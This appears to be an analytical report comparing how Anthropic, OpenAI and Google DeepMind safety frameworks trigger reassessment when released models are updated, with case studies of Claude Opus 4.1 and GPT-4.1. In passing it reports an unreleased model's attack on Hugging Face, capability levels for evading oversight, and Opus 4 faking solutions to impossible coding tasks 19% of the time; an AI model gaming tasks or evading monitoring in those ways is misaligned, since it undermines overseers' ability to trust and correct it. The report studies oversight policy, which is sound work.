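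The planned measures for this threshold include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work that other AI systems search for signs of trouble, and systematic checks on Claude's behavior. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed another of these measures, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards, on 6 October.

None of this affects when Anthropic must reassess a released model. Risk Reports are still due every three to six months, and the wording of both off-cycle triggers is unchanged. The determination doesn't start the 30-day period by itself, because that rule applies to a model already in internal use and the determination is about models Anthropic expects to have.

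Only the duty of external review becomes stricter. Anthropic plans to have at least one outside reviewer examine its Risk Reports once it reaches this threshold. A firmer clause requires a full review whenever a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Since Anthropic denies that Mythos 5.2 has crossed it, the company could argue that this requirement doesn't yet apply.

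Anthropic then went further than the policy required. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). During the pause, the trigger for public releases rarely applies, and the 30-day rule for internal models matters more. Models already on sale stay in use, and their memory stores continue to grow.

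## What does OpenAI's framework require when a released model changes?

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to reassess a released model if a change could plausibly take it past a capability threshold that its current safeguards don't cover. The framework sets no date for checking and no numerical definition of a large change, so reassessment depends mostly on whether someone at OpenAI thinks the change matters.

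OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework on 18 August 2026, but the new version doesn't seem to have appeared by late November. On 5 November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and rated it Critical, still using version 2's scale, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. In mid-November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the framework's mix of automated tests and deeper expert assessments.

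The replacement for version 2 of OpenAI's framework is later than OpenAI planned. In version 2, OpenAI said it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model". On 1 September it rated Astra Critical and set out the safeguards in its announcement, without a new version of the framework. Constantin reports that outside organisations will take part in the revision, and that in July OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team, which was responsible for the framework.

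### What the scope list covers

Version 2 applies to "any new or updated deployment" with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. A Safeguards Report describes how a particular deployment could lead to severe harm and what protects against it. OpenAI therefore assesses a model together with the way people can use it.

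OpenAI's test compares the product with a fixed threshold. Under Anthropic's rule, a small model can improve a lot without a new analysis if Anthropic has already analysed a stronger model. OpenAI would have to review the small model once it came near a threshold, unless a Safeguards Report already covered the risk.

OpenAI gives four examples of deployments the framework covers. One is "every frontier model" it plans to deploy externally, such as o1 or o3, which were new reasoning models with new names. OpenAI doesn't define "frontier model", so it is unclear whether a new checkpoint under an existing name would count.

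Another is "any agentic system" that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use. An agentic system includes its scaffold, the software around the model, so a better scaffold could bring a product into scope even if the weights stay the same. An agent that only catches up with the best existing ones doesn't fit this example, however much it has improved.

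A large enough change in the conditions under which OpenAI deploys an existing model can also count, but only if it makes the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI's examples of such changes are "enabling finetuning, releasing weights, or significant new features". This clause covers products that change while the model stays the same.

The last example is "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. In a footnote, OpenAI also includes models that it fine-tunes or quantizes. Quantizing a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it costs less to run. If the original model was below High, these derivatives ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability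 has risen significantly.

The footnote exempted more models in April 2025 than it does now. At the time, OpenAI said that even its most advanced models couldn't yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It now rates GPT-5.6 Cyber High and both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber Critical, so versions derived from these models aren't exempt.

Updates may also avoid a new assessment because, once a Safeguards Report covers the risks at High, the general test requires one only if an update might bring the model to Critical. There is no threshold above Critical, so an update that doubled Astra's ability to break into computers would not reach a new cyber threshold. A sensible evaluator would object that safeguards built for the weaker model no longer address the risk, but OpenAI gives no guidance on how much stronger a model must become before that is true.

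### How a report stops applying

The Capabilities Report contains the results of what OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, automated tests with warning levels set in advance, and anything that affects how to interpret those results. The Safeguards Report matches each plausible route to severe harm with specific safeguards, gives evidence that they work, and estimates the risk that remains. Both reports depend on assumptions about how people can access the model.

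Suppose OpenAI offers a model only through its own servers, and the Safeguards Report relies on software and staff to catch misuse. If OpenAI then releases the weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, where OpenAI can't monitor them. The Capabilities Report may no longer be adequate either, because OpenAI adapts its tests to the access it expects attackers to have. It would fine-tune a model during testing if it planned to release the weights, but not necessarily if it planned to keep them private.

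It is less clear whether wider access requires a new Safeguards Report. CNA reports that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a few customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access tier for authorised security work, and that all approved customers would get it over the following weeks. OpenAI has vetted all of these customers, and gradual release to wider groups is one of the safeguards suggested in version 2, so a single report could reasonably cover the whole plan. If OpenAI later stopped vetting customers, that report would clearly no longer cover the release.

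When a change brings a product into scope, OpenAI runs the scalable evaluations before deployment and sends a new Capabilities Report to its Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the product has crossed a threshold, recommend no further action, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. If the product has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews the safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, request more evidence or propose safer conditions. OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse safeguards from earlier ones, so a second round could be much quicker.

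The Safety Advisory Group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Its power is limited, because the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members and makes the final decision about deployment. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision.

This process starts only when someone refers a change to the group. OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives and the group's decisions, but it has no similar rule for updates that nobody referred. It promises to publish results only for "major deployments". An outsider who noticed a small update to ChatGPT usually couldn't tell whether OpenAI had assessed it, decided it didn't need assessing, or never considered whether it did.

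### Is memory a "significant new feature"?

OpenAI does not mention a memory feature in version 2, but it lists "limiting persistence or state" among the possible safeguards against a misaligned model. The idea is that a model may be unable to cause severe harm if it can't run for long enough or retain what it needs. If a Safeguards Report relied on this limit as one of its safeguards, adding persistent memory would remove it, and the clause on deployment conditions would clearly apply.

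Most reports probably rely on other safeguards. For biological weapons, OpenAI might rely on the model's trained refusals and on filters that screen conversations. It could argue that a feature that remembers details such as a user's allergies leaves both intact. It could also argue that the Capabilities Report already covers a model with memory, because its evaluators used "the best presently-available scaffolds". That second argument would be good only if those scaffolds included a memory filled with relevant material.

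On the most natural reading, launching long-term memory for a powerful agent counts as a significant new feature, while launching a memory that holds a short list of facts about a chat user may or may not. The clause fits poorly with what the memory later accumulates, because OpenAI changes nothing when a customer's agent saves another note. The general test doesn't help much, because it requires a new or updated deployment.

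OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. This could apply to an old memory store as easily as to a new product, but the evidence that prompts the review might be a successful attack.

### Finding a gain that nobody expected

The clause on incremental updates requires OpenAI to test an update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable, but OpenAI would usually need to test the update to discover this. A simple test can partly solve this problem by showing whether a more demanding one is worthwhile. If OpenAI ran its scalable evaluations on every update, it would probably catch most large gains in capability. But it requires them only for deployments that the framework already covers, and whether a small update is covered may depend on the gain.

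Other evidence can fill some of the gap. Developers run ordinary benchmarks to see how well an update performs, and a large improvement in coding would be a reason to check its hacking ability. An improvement in troubleshooting laboratory work could easily go unnoticed if none of the benchmarks tested it. Customers and misuse investigators may also notice new abilities, but only once the update is in use.

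The word "unexpectedly" creates another problem, because a model can also reach High through gains that were forecast. Suppose High begins at 100 on an invented scale, and OpenAI last tested a model at 88. It then releases five updates, each of which adds three points, as forecast. The model reaches the threshold with the fourth update and finishes at 103. The general test should still cover the later updates, since they have a plausible chance of reaching High, but only if someone adds up all the gains since the last test instead of judging each update on its own.

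OpenAI partly allows for such drift. It treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do, and says it takes this uncertainty into account. It also watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. But it can improve an evaluation without running it on models it has already released. The beta framework's trigger, a doubling of effective compute, would also have missed small updates, but at least it didn't depend on anyone's suspicion.

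The attack on Hugging Face showed that such judgments can go badly wrong. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model responsible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin gives his account). The case is only indirect evidence about updates to public products, because the model was an unreleased research model and monitoring is different from a capability assessment. Still, OpenAI had made a precaution depend on its own prior estimate of a model's ability, and the scope list has the same weakness.

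Afterwards OpenAI made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which takes roughly 20% more compute. A similar rule for updates would require running the scalable evaluations on every updated model above some level of capability. This would cost money and occasionally delay a harmless release, but the tests are automated, so the burden should be tolerable.

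### Safety reviews before release, investigations afterwards

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the handling of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before it moves to the next stage, according to a summary on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions but doesn't have to check every one.

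During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring it. In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily a monitor can follow what it is doing. Some of these tests replay records of past coding sessions to see how the new model would act.

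Public release requires more evaluations. For its most advanced models, OpenAI repeats automated attacks on the safeguards and publishes a system card. It also sends the most capable of these models to outside testers. Staff review alerts from internal use for signs that the underlying model's behaviour has changed.

日本時事新聞 describes no recurring safety review after release. Instead, OpenAI relies on filters and investigations at that stage. In the investigations, AI agents and people look for misbehaviour by the model itself and for users who are planning cyberattacks, working on biological weapons or using the model's answers to copy it. Investigators can connect activity across several accounts, which a filter on one conversation can't do. OpenAI investigates safeguard failures even when no one was harmed.

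An investigation could well give OpenAI a reason to test a model again, but OpenAI has no obligation to retest if it has no such reason. A new version might go through the stages from the beginning if OpenAI treats it as a new model. A memory feature added to an old model has no obvious place in this scheme, because the model is already at the last stage. The November post mainly adds to version 2 an earlier check, before employees start using a model in their ordinary work.

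OpenAI's new outside assessors are also focusing on the period before release. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will work inside the company. Their initial work covers "models during training and internal use", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He approved of the four choices but argued that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. The early focus is understandable after an attack by an unreleased model, but it leaves OpenAI's own staff to assess changes to public products.

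### The six-monthly decision in the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal duties published on 28 May 2026, is stricter about released models than version 2. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its Model Report, which documents a model's risks and safeguards, if it has reasonable grounds to think that its basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". It must complete a risk assessment before updating the report. OpenAI's examples of what could undermine that basis are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and serious incidents.

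Under this rule, a gain from post-training counts even if OpenAI expected it. The rule's reference to a model's use also fits memory better than "significant new features" does, because use can change gradually. If thousands of firms let their agents build up notes on their computer networks, OpenAI could conclude that the model's use had become riskier even though it had launched nothing.

When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons may no longer hold. For an agent with memory, OpenAI could note that its tests covered a month of stored notes and that its conclusion might fail after a year. Evaluators would then know what to look for. However, the framework does not require OpenAI to include memory among these conditions.

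| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of a released model | Matters if the gain is unexpectedly significant, or if the model could reach a threshold that no Safeguards Report covers | Matters if it undermines the case for accepting the risks, for example through a material change in capabilities |
| New features or uses | Matter if an existing report no longer reasonably applies | Matter if they materially increase risk |
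| Regular check | None | A decision every six months, for the most capable models |
| Result | Tests before the changed product is deployed | Risk assessment and an updated report |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |

The six-monthly check requires OpenAI only to decide whether to update the report. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI may not know whether capabilities have changed unless it tests the model.

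The exception for an upcoming release could leave an older model permanently unexamined. Suppose a decision is due on 1 June and OpenAI plans to launch a stronger model on 20 June. OpenAI can skip the update for the old model, which customers may keep using for years. By December the old model may no longer be among the "most capable", in which case the six-monthly check doesn't apply to it.

OpenAI also describes "light touch" evaluations for when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed. Running these on every update would largely solve the problem of unexpected gains, since a quick test could show whether a full assessment was necessary. However, OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run them.

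Version 2 is stricter about timing. If it covers a change, OpenAI must test the product before deploying it, whereas the rule on Model Reports can take effect after customers have the new version. The governance framework has more legal weight, because OpenAI designates it as the framework that California requires the company to publish and follow, and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. European officials could reasonably ask for evidence that OpenAI had made a six-monthly decision, but OpenAI could satisfy them with a well-documented decision to change nothing.

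## What does Google DeepMind's framework require when a released model changes?

Google DeepMind's framework requires a brief check of new checkpoints after a round of post-training. It requires a full set of dangerous-capability tests only if a new version has improved enough to cast doubt on the company's reasons for accepting its risks. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises such a routine check in its main framework. But because the check is tied to training, product changes made through memory or new tools are covered only by much looser wording.

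Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, still seems to be in force. It was the newest version on the company's list on 23 September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). In October, the company used the framework's thresholds to assess Gemini 4 Argon, a new frontier model. Each earlier version lasted about seven to nine months, so a replacement could come soon.

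### What counts as a new model

Google DeepMind conducts a "critical capability assessment" before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Evaluators run "early warning evaluations", which are tests designed around particular threats, such as help with a cyberattack. They combine the results with other evidence to estimate how close the model is to each capability threshold.

The thresholds come in two tiers. Critical Capability Levels mark a risk of severe harm, while Tracked Capability Levels, introduced in version 3.1, mark a risk of significant but not severe harm. There are five critical levels: one for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats, one for cyberattacks, one for harmful manipulation and two for AI research. There are two tracked levels, one for CBRN threats and one for a model's ability to evade human oversight.

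Checkpoints count as versions of one model, whatever the company calls them, if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, meaning the large initial run. A release whose base capabilities come mainly from a different foundational run counts as a new model. Gemini 3.1 Pro is probably a version of Gemini 3 Pro, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes it as based on that model.

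This is clearer than OpenAI's framework, which leaves "frontier model" undefined, but outsiders may struggle to apply it. For example, Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) lists three more Gemini 4 models, Neon, Carbon and Hydrogen. They have the same version number as Argon but may not come from the same training run.

"Frontier" is also a relative term. It covers models whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models", so a model can lose that status without changing, because Google DeepMind builds better ones. For models that aren't on the frontier, the company says only that it "may" check for changes in capability. An old model may have weaker safeguards, and customers can go on using it for a long time, though the company could reasonably reply that such a model is usually less capable than others it has already assessed.

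### The check after post-training

Google DeepMind calls the brief check a material capability change assessment. For an updated frontier model, the procedure is roughly as follows.

1. The company finishes a post-training run and compares "various checkpoints" with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment.
2. Staff look for meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance.
3. If they find any, they decide whether the gain could materially undermine the justification for accepting the model's risks. To help them decide, they may run short versions of the early warning evaluations.
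4. If they think it could, the new version needs another critical capability assessment.

The comparison uses the model's provenance (where it came from), size, modality (whether it handles text, images or sound) and scores on general benchmarks. This information is easy to collect because developers already have most of it, so frequent checks are realistic.

These inputs could easily miss a specialised gain. Suppose a developer trains a model further on thousands of worked examples of security flaws. The new version has the same size and modality, and its general scores rise by only 1%, but it can now break into twice as many test systems. Its provenance might help staff notice the gain, if they take "provenance" to include the data used in the latest training run. Google DeepMind doesn't say how far back or in how much detail they should look.

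Changes in a model's inclinations are also hard to detect with these benchmarks. A version that had become more willing to deceive its users could score as well as before in mathematics. A better scaffold or a store of notes wouldn't affect the scores either, unless the benchmark runs used it.

The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show that general ability and dangerous ability can be only loosely connected. The model clearly beat Gemini 3 Pro on a range of general benchmarks. In tests of manipulation, its strongest effect on people's beliefs, relative to a comparison without AI, was the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. In tests of situational awareness (how well a model can work out the details of its own deployment), it succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Evaluators found both results by running the full assessment, and could have inferred little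 about either from general scores alone.

### An extra condition since April 2026

Under version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, Google DeepMind would conduct a further risk assessment of a later version of a model if that version had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Version 3.1 adds the condition that the gain could undermine the case for accepting the risks. On paper, fewer updates now require a full assessment, although evaluators may always have ignored gains that had no bearing on safety.

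The company did not draw attention to this change. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) covers version 3.1 in a short note added later. The note mentions the tracked levels and more detail on the risk process, but not the extra condition. The framework's own list of changes is equally brief on this point.

A good argument for the new condition is that a full round of biological and cyber tests would probably waste evaluators' time if a model far below every threshold got better at translating Portuguese. However, staff must judge whether a gain is dangerous before they run the tests that measure danger. The short evaluations would mostly solve this problem, but they are optional.

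How the condition applies depends on why the company originally accepted the model. If the model had reached no critical or tracked level, the framework treats its risk as acceptable for that reason alone, so an update matters only if it could take the model to one. If the model had already reached a level, the company accepted it because of its safeguards, and a gain in capability could make those safeguards inadequate without taking the model to a new level. For example, filters that were adequate when the model was mediocre at hacking may no longer be adequate once it excels at it.

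Google DeepMind's rule handles this second situation better than OpenAI's general test, which gives no clear reason to reassess a model already rated Critical. Google DeepMind's rule requires evaluators to ask whether the old argument still holds, at least when they have noticed a material gain.

### Why the baseline matters

A new version is always compared with the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment. Gains across several small updates therefore count together, which limits how far the model can drift from that checkpoint.

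New versions of Google's smaller models can follow one another quickly. In Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash is dated 19 May 2026, and those for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash are dated 21 July, 13 August and 2 September. Suppose all four came from one foundational run and only 3.5 Flash had a full assessment. Staff checking 3.8 Flash would have to compare it with 3.5 Flash. A comparison with 3.7 Flash, from three weeks earlier, might well have shown no change worth testing.

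Anthropic's rule for public releases is also based on comparing a model with earlier ones, but a short published analysis can reset the baseline. At Google DeepMind, only a full assessment resets it. If staff run the brief check and decide that an update is harmless, they still compare the next version with the old baseline.

A fixed baseline also stops the company from choosing a flattering comparison. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator thezvi complains that Google DeepMind's safety report on that model switched between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the comparison, so that the new model always came out ahead. Switching baselines would matter more in a decision about whether to test than it does in a launch report.

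The rule has two weaknesses. Google DeepMind doesn't define "material", and comparing a model with the baseline reveals accumulated gains only in abilities that the check measures. Ten small improvements in laboratory troubleshooting would go undetected if none of the general benchmarks tested that skill.

### Alert thresholds and the safety buffer

An alert threshold is set slightly below a Critical Capability Level and is meant to signal that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The tracked levels have no alert thresholds.

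According to the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, if a frontier model stays below the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular round of testing won't reach the critical level. The safety buffer is the gap between that threshold and the critical level, so it has to be larger than the progress the company expects between rounds.

When it published that card in February 2026, the company said it tested models "at a fixed cadence" and after any significant jump in capability. Version 3.1 refers to an assessment "cycle" without giving its length, whereas version 1.0 set a target interval in months. The company may follow an internal schedule, but outsiders could not tell whether it had missed a date.

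Without a set date for the next full assessment, whether the buffer is large enough depends on how big a gain staff treat as material. Suppose that, on an invented scale, the critical level is 100, the alert threshold is 90, and the last fully assessed version scored 89. If staff treat any gain of 5 points as material, they will notice a later version by the time it reaches 94. If they react only to gains of 15 points, a version could reach 103 first. The buffer therefore has to be at least as large as the smallest gain that counts as material. The framework doesn't give the size of either, and the calculation works only if the brief check detects the dangerous ability.

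When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind says it will assess how close the model is to the critical level, analyse the risk and prepare a response plan. The plan usually involves stronger safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the company may instead raise the alert threshold. That is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but it also means that a model can reach the threshold without any new safeguards being added.

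In cybersecurity, the system seems to have given Google DeepMind useful warning most of a year in advance. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, reached the cyber alert threshold, so evaluators did extra testing on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found it better at cyber tasks but still below the critical level. By October 2026, according to a passage that thezvi quotes, Google DeepMind could no longer rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching that level.

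### Scaffolds, and releases to trusted testers

Version 3.1 keeps version 2.0's aim of testing models with scaffolding and other augmentations, and it lists inference compute (the computing a model uses while it answers) among them. Evaluators will only "seek to apply" these augmentations, and they have to predict how others will use the model. The later invention of a better scaffold doesn't by itself trigger a new check.

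More inference compute doesn't always make a model more dangerous. Evaluators ran cyber tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think, a mode that spends more computing on each problem. After allowing for cost, they found that the model did considerably worse with Deep Think. Even with large amounts of computing, it showed no sign of greater ability. Other augmentations could behave differently, so it helps to test them.

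Google DeepMind may skip the full assessment under one explicit exception, for a low-risk external deployment such as a release to a small number of trusted testers. For the exception to apply, an internal governance body must decide that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a critical or tracked level.

This exception could matter for a staged release like Carbon's. Google planned to give the model first to some cyber defenders and then to more trusted partners, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026). In November, Google made it available to developers, businesses and consumers. The exception may have covered the early stages, but it couldn't have covered the last one. The framework sets no maximum number of testers, so a company that uses the exception has to judge when a trial is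 no longer small.

The exception applies to releases outside the company. Internal use doesn't require a critical capability assessment. But once a model has reached certain capability levels related to AI research or evading oversight, a governance body must accept the remaining risk before any high-risk internal deployment, such as using the model to automate AI research.

### When there is no new checkpoint

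If nobody has trained the model further, the main route to a new assessment is post-market monitoring, or tracking how the model behaves and how people use it after release. Google DeepMind says its risk assessments, safety cases (structured arguments that the company has reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level) and safeguards "may be updated as a result".

Suppose investigators find that several users have bypassed a model's filters and received real help with a cyberattack. The company may then revise its safety case, or decide that the incident doesn't justify a revision. The only mandatory step is to submit any material revision to the governance body for review. That review might change the risk assessment.

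This route applies mainly to models that have already reached a critical or tracked level, because others have no safety case or assessment of remaining risk to revise. For a model below every level, the company says only in general terms that it analyses information from monitoring "as appropriate". Monitoring is also better at finding misuse than at finding growing ability. According to thezvi's summary of the Argon report, the company looks for signs of intentional misuse and takes action against accounts. An honest customer whose agent has become steadily more capable would give the company no reason to investigate.

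Google DeepMind's framework lists "capability improvements after the risk assessment" among several factors that evaluators could consider when they assess the risk that remains after safeguards. It doesn't require them to consider it. Evaluators might, for example, ask whether the safeguards would still work if an agent kept a year of notes.

Two other provisions could catch a change that happens without an update to the model. Google DeepMind firmly promises "periodic" risk assessments for any model that reaches its level for evading oversight, called Stealth and Situational Awareness. This is the closest version 3.1 comes to requiring scheduled reviews, although the company doesn't say how often it will do them. The promise may soon matter, since Google DeepMind couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching this level without safeguards.

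One of the levels for AI research depends on what people have done with a model, including after its release. A model reaches this level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" so much that progress is substantially faster than in the past. The same checkpoint could therefore reach the level later, once researchers had learned to use it better. Google DeepMind expects such acceleration to come from models combined with workflows, and says it may use information about its own progress to detect it.

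### What is firm and what is optional

Google DeepMind states some firm commitments with "will" and others in the present tense, as in "we conduct". It uses "may", "seek to" or "as needed" for optional steps.

| Situation | Commitment | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| First external release of a new frontier model | Full assessment beforehand | Skipping it for a low-risk release |
| End of a post-training run | Brief check on "various checkpoints" | Short early warning evaluations |
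| Update to a model off the frontier | None | Brief check |
| Model reaches an alert threshold | Risk analysis and response plan | Outside experts, or a new alert threshold |
| Progress is too fast for the safety buffer | None | More frequent tests or different alert thresholds |
| Model reaches the stealth level | Periodic risk assessments | How often |
| Monitoring produces new evidence | Internal review of any material change to a safety case | Whether to make a change |

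The commitment to a brief check is a little weaker than it looks, because "various checkpoints" needn't mean every checkpoint and, according to the framework's glossary, these checks "typically" follow post-training. Google DeepMind is free not to run the short early warning evaluations on an otherwise ordinary update, even though they would be the best way to find a dangerous gain in capability.

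The difference may have legal consequences. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have written a separate document for California's Senate Bill 53, as a member of the research organisation GovAI notes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. If the company relies on this framework to comply with that law, it could violate it by skipping the brief check, but probably not by skipping the optional tests.

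### Critics of internal judgment

Google DeepMind's staff decide whether a gain is material, whether it undermines the earlier case and whether a release is low-risk. The GovAI post describes the clearer account of when and how the company reassesses new versions as an improvement, but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. The framework doesn't specify when outside experts take part or what they can see. Its governance section is one paragraph and, as the post notes, doesn't state who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

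For small updates, that last gap seems the most serious. If an evaluator thinks a new version needs a full assessment and a product manager disagrees, the framework doesn't specify whose view prevails. The post suggests Google DeepMind could publish regular reports on overall risk, as Anthropic does.

In thezvi's view, all the leading developers are moving towards holistic assessments, in which they run many tests and then decide how the results look. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe. He has found the three companies' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

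Google DeepMind partly accepts the point, writing in its framework that the science of risk assessment is still developing, so its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The old compute multiples showed that a rigid number can be wrong too, so this is a fair reason to use judgment, but it is a weaker reason to keep that judgment private.

The company's record on publishing safety information has improved. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had been released without a model card, apparently breaking the company's public promises. A spokesperson replied that the model had been tested before release, but outsiders could not check this. For Argon, the company published a 217-page report and said that navigating the risks of fast-improving models "requires greater transparency and accountability to the public". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon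 Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

That substantially answers the critics on new flagship models, although thezvi found many of the scores impossible to interpret. It answers them much less well on later updates. The framework doesn't require the company to publish its brief checks, so if staff decide that a new version needs no further assessment, the public may never see their reasons.

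## How have the companies applied these rules to real updates?

The companies have usually compared an update with a model they had already tested. If they judged the update no more capable, they ran fewer tests or relied on the old results. That reasoning is sound when the earlier tests were thorough and covered the right dangers, but outsiders have often had little evidence to check it. This approach also gives no protection when an update changes how a model treats people, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o.

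### Claude Opus 4.1 and the "notably more capable" test

On 5 August 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Claude Opus 4 from May. Version 2.2 of its policy required comprehensive tests only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had them, which meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. In its *System Card Addendum* (2025), Anthropic concluded that the update met neither condition. Opus 4 was less than three months old, and Anthropic judged that effective compute hadn't risen fourfold, but it published no estimate.

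The company ran automated tests anyway, and their results are the best public evidence for its conclusion.

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Creative biology | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Second long virology task | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| AI research task on text-based reinforcement learning | 0.625 | 0.425 |

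Anthropic attributed the lower scores to normal fluctuation, which is plausible. But if chance can cut a score by a third, a modest gain on the same test could easily go unnoticed.

Anthropic's threshold on the software problems was 50%, or 21 of the 42. Two more updates with the same gain would have raised the model's score to 22. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy guarded against small gains adding up in this way by keeping Opus 4 as the baseline until the next comprehensive tests.

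Anthropic left out the expensive work: trials with human participants, attacks by expert testers and a survey of its own staff. It also didn't ask its government partners to test the model again, arguing that their assessments of Opus 4 were still relevant. thezvi points out in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* that Anthropic could have skipped all the policy's tests. He also relays a claim by the coding platform Windsurf that the model improved by one standard deviation on its benchmark for junior developers. Both points could be right, since customers may notice a gain in coding that has little effect on the risk of catastrophe.

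Through the optional tests, Anthropic also discovered an error in its published results for Opus 4. When told not to fake solutions to impossible coding tasks, the model still did so 19% of the time, not 5%. Anthropic published the correct figure in the addendum and corrected the original Claude 4 system card four weeks later, according to the card's changelog (Anthropic, 2025). This error concerned cheating rather than dangerous capabilities, but a similar mistake in a baseline could make an update look safer or riskier than it is.

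### Weaker than a model the company has already tested

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025, the day before version 2 of its framework replaced the beta. Under the beta, OpenAI had promised to run enough evaluations to catch any "non-trivial capability change". GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. When OpenAI had paid graders compare websites built by the two models, they preferred the GPT-4.1 website 80% of the time. These gains were not trivial, but OpenAI published no system card, so outsiders couldn't tell which of the framework's tests it had run.

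OpenAI answered that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety, wrote in a post that it added no new modalities or ways of interacting and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence" (quoted in Windows Report, *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT but drops an older model*). He called the safety considerations substantial but different from those for frontier models.

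Version 2 was in force by then. It doesn't define "frontier model", so OpenAI could in effect decide for itself whether GPT-4.1 was one.

Heidecke's argument is fairly convincing for dangerous abilities, because a less able model probably adds little risk if the public can already use o3. It is less convincing for safeguards, because developers train each model to refuse harmful requests, and a less able model may be easier to persuade to comply. In May, OpenAI gave critics some of what they wanted by opening a Safety Evaluations Hub with results for its models. McKay reports in *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT* that the company plans to update the hub alongside major releases.

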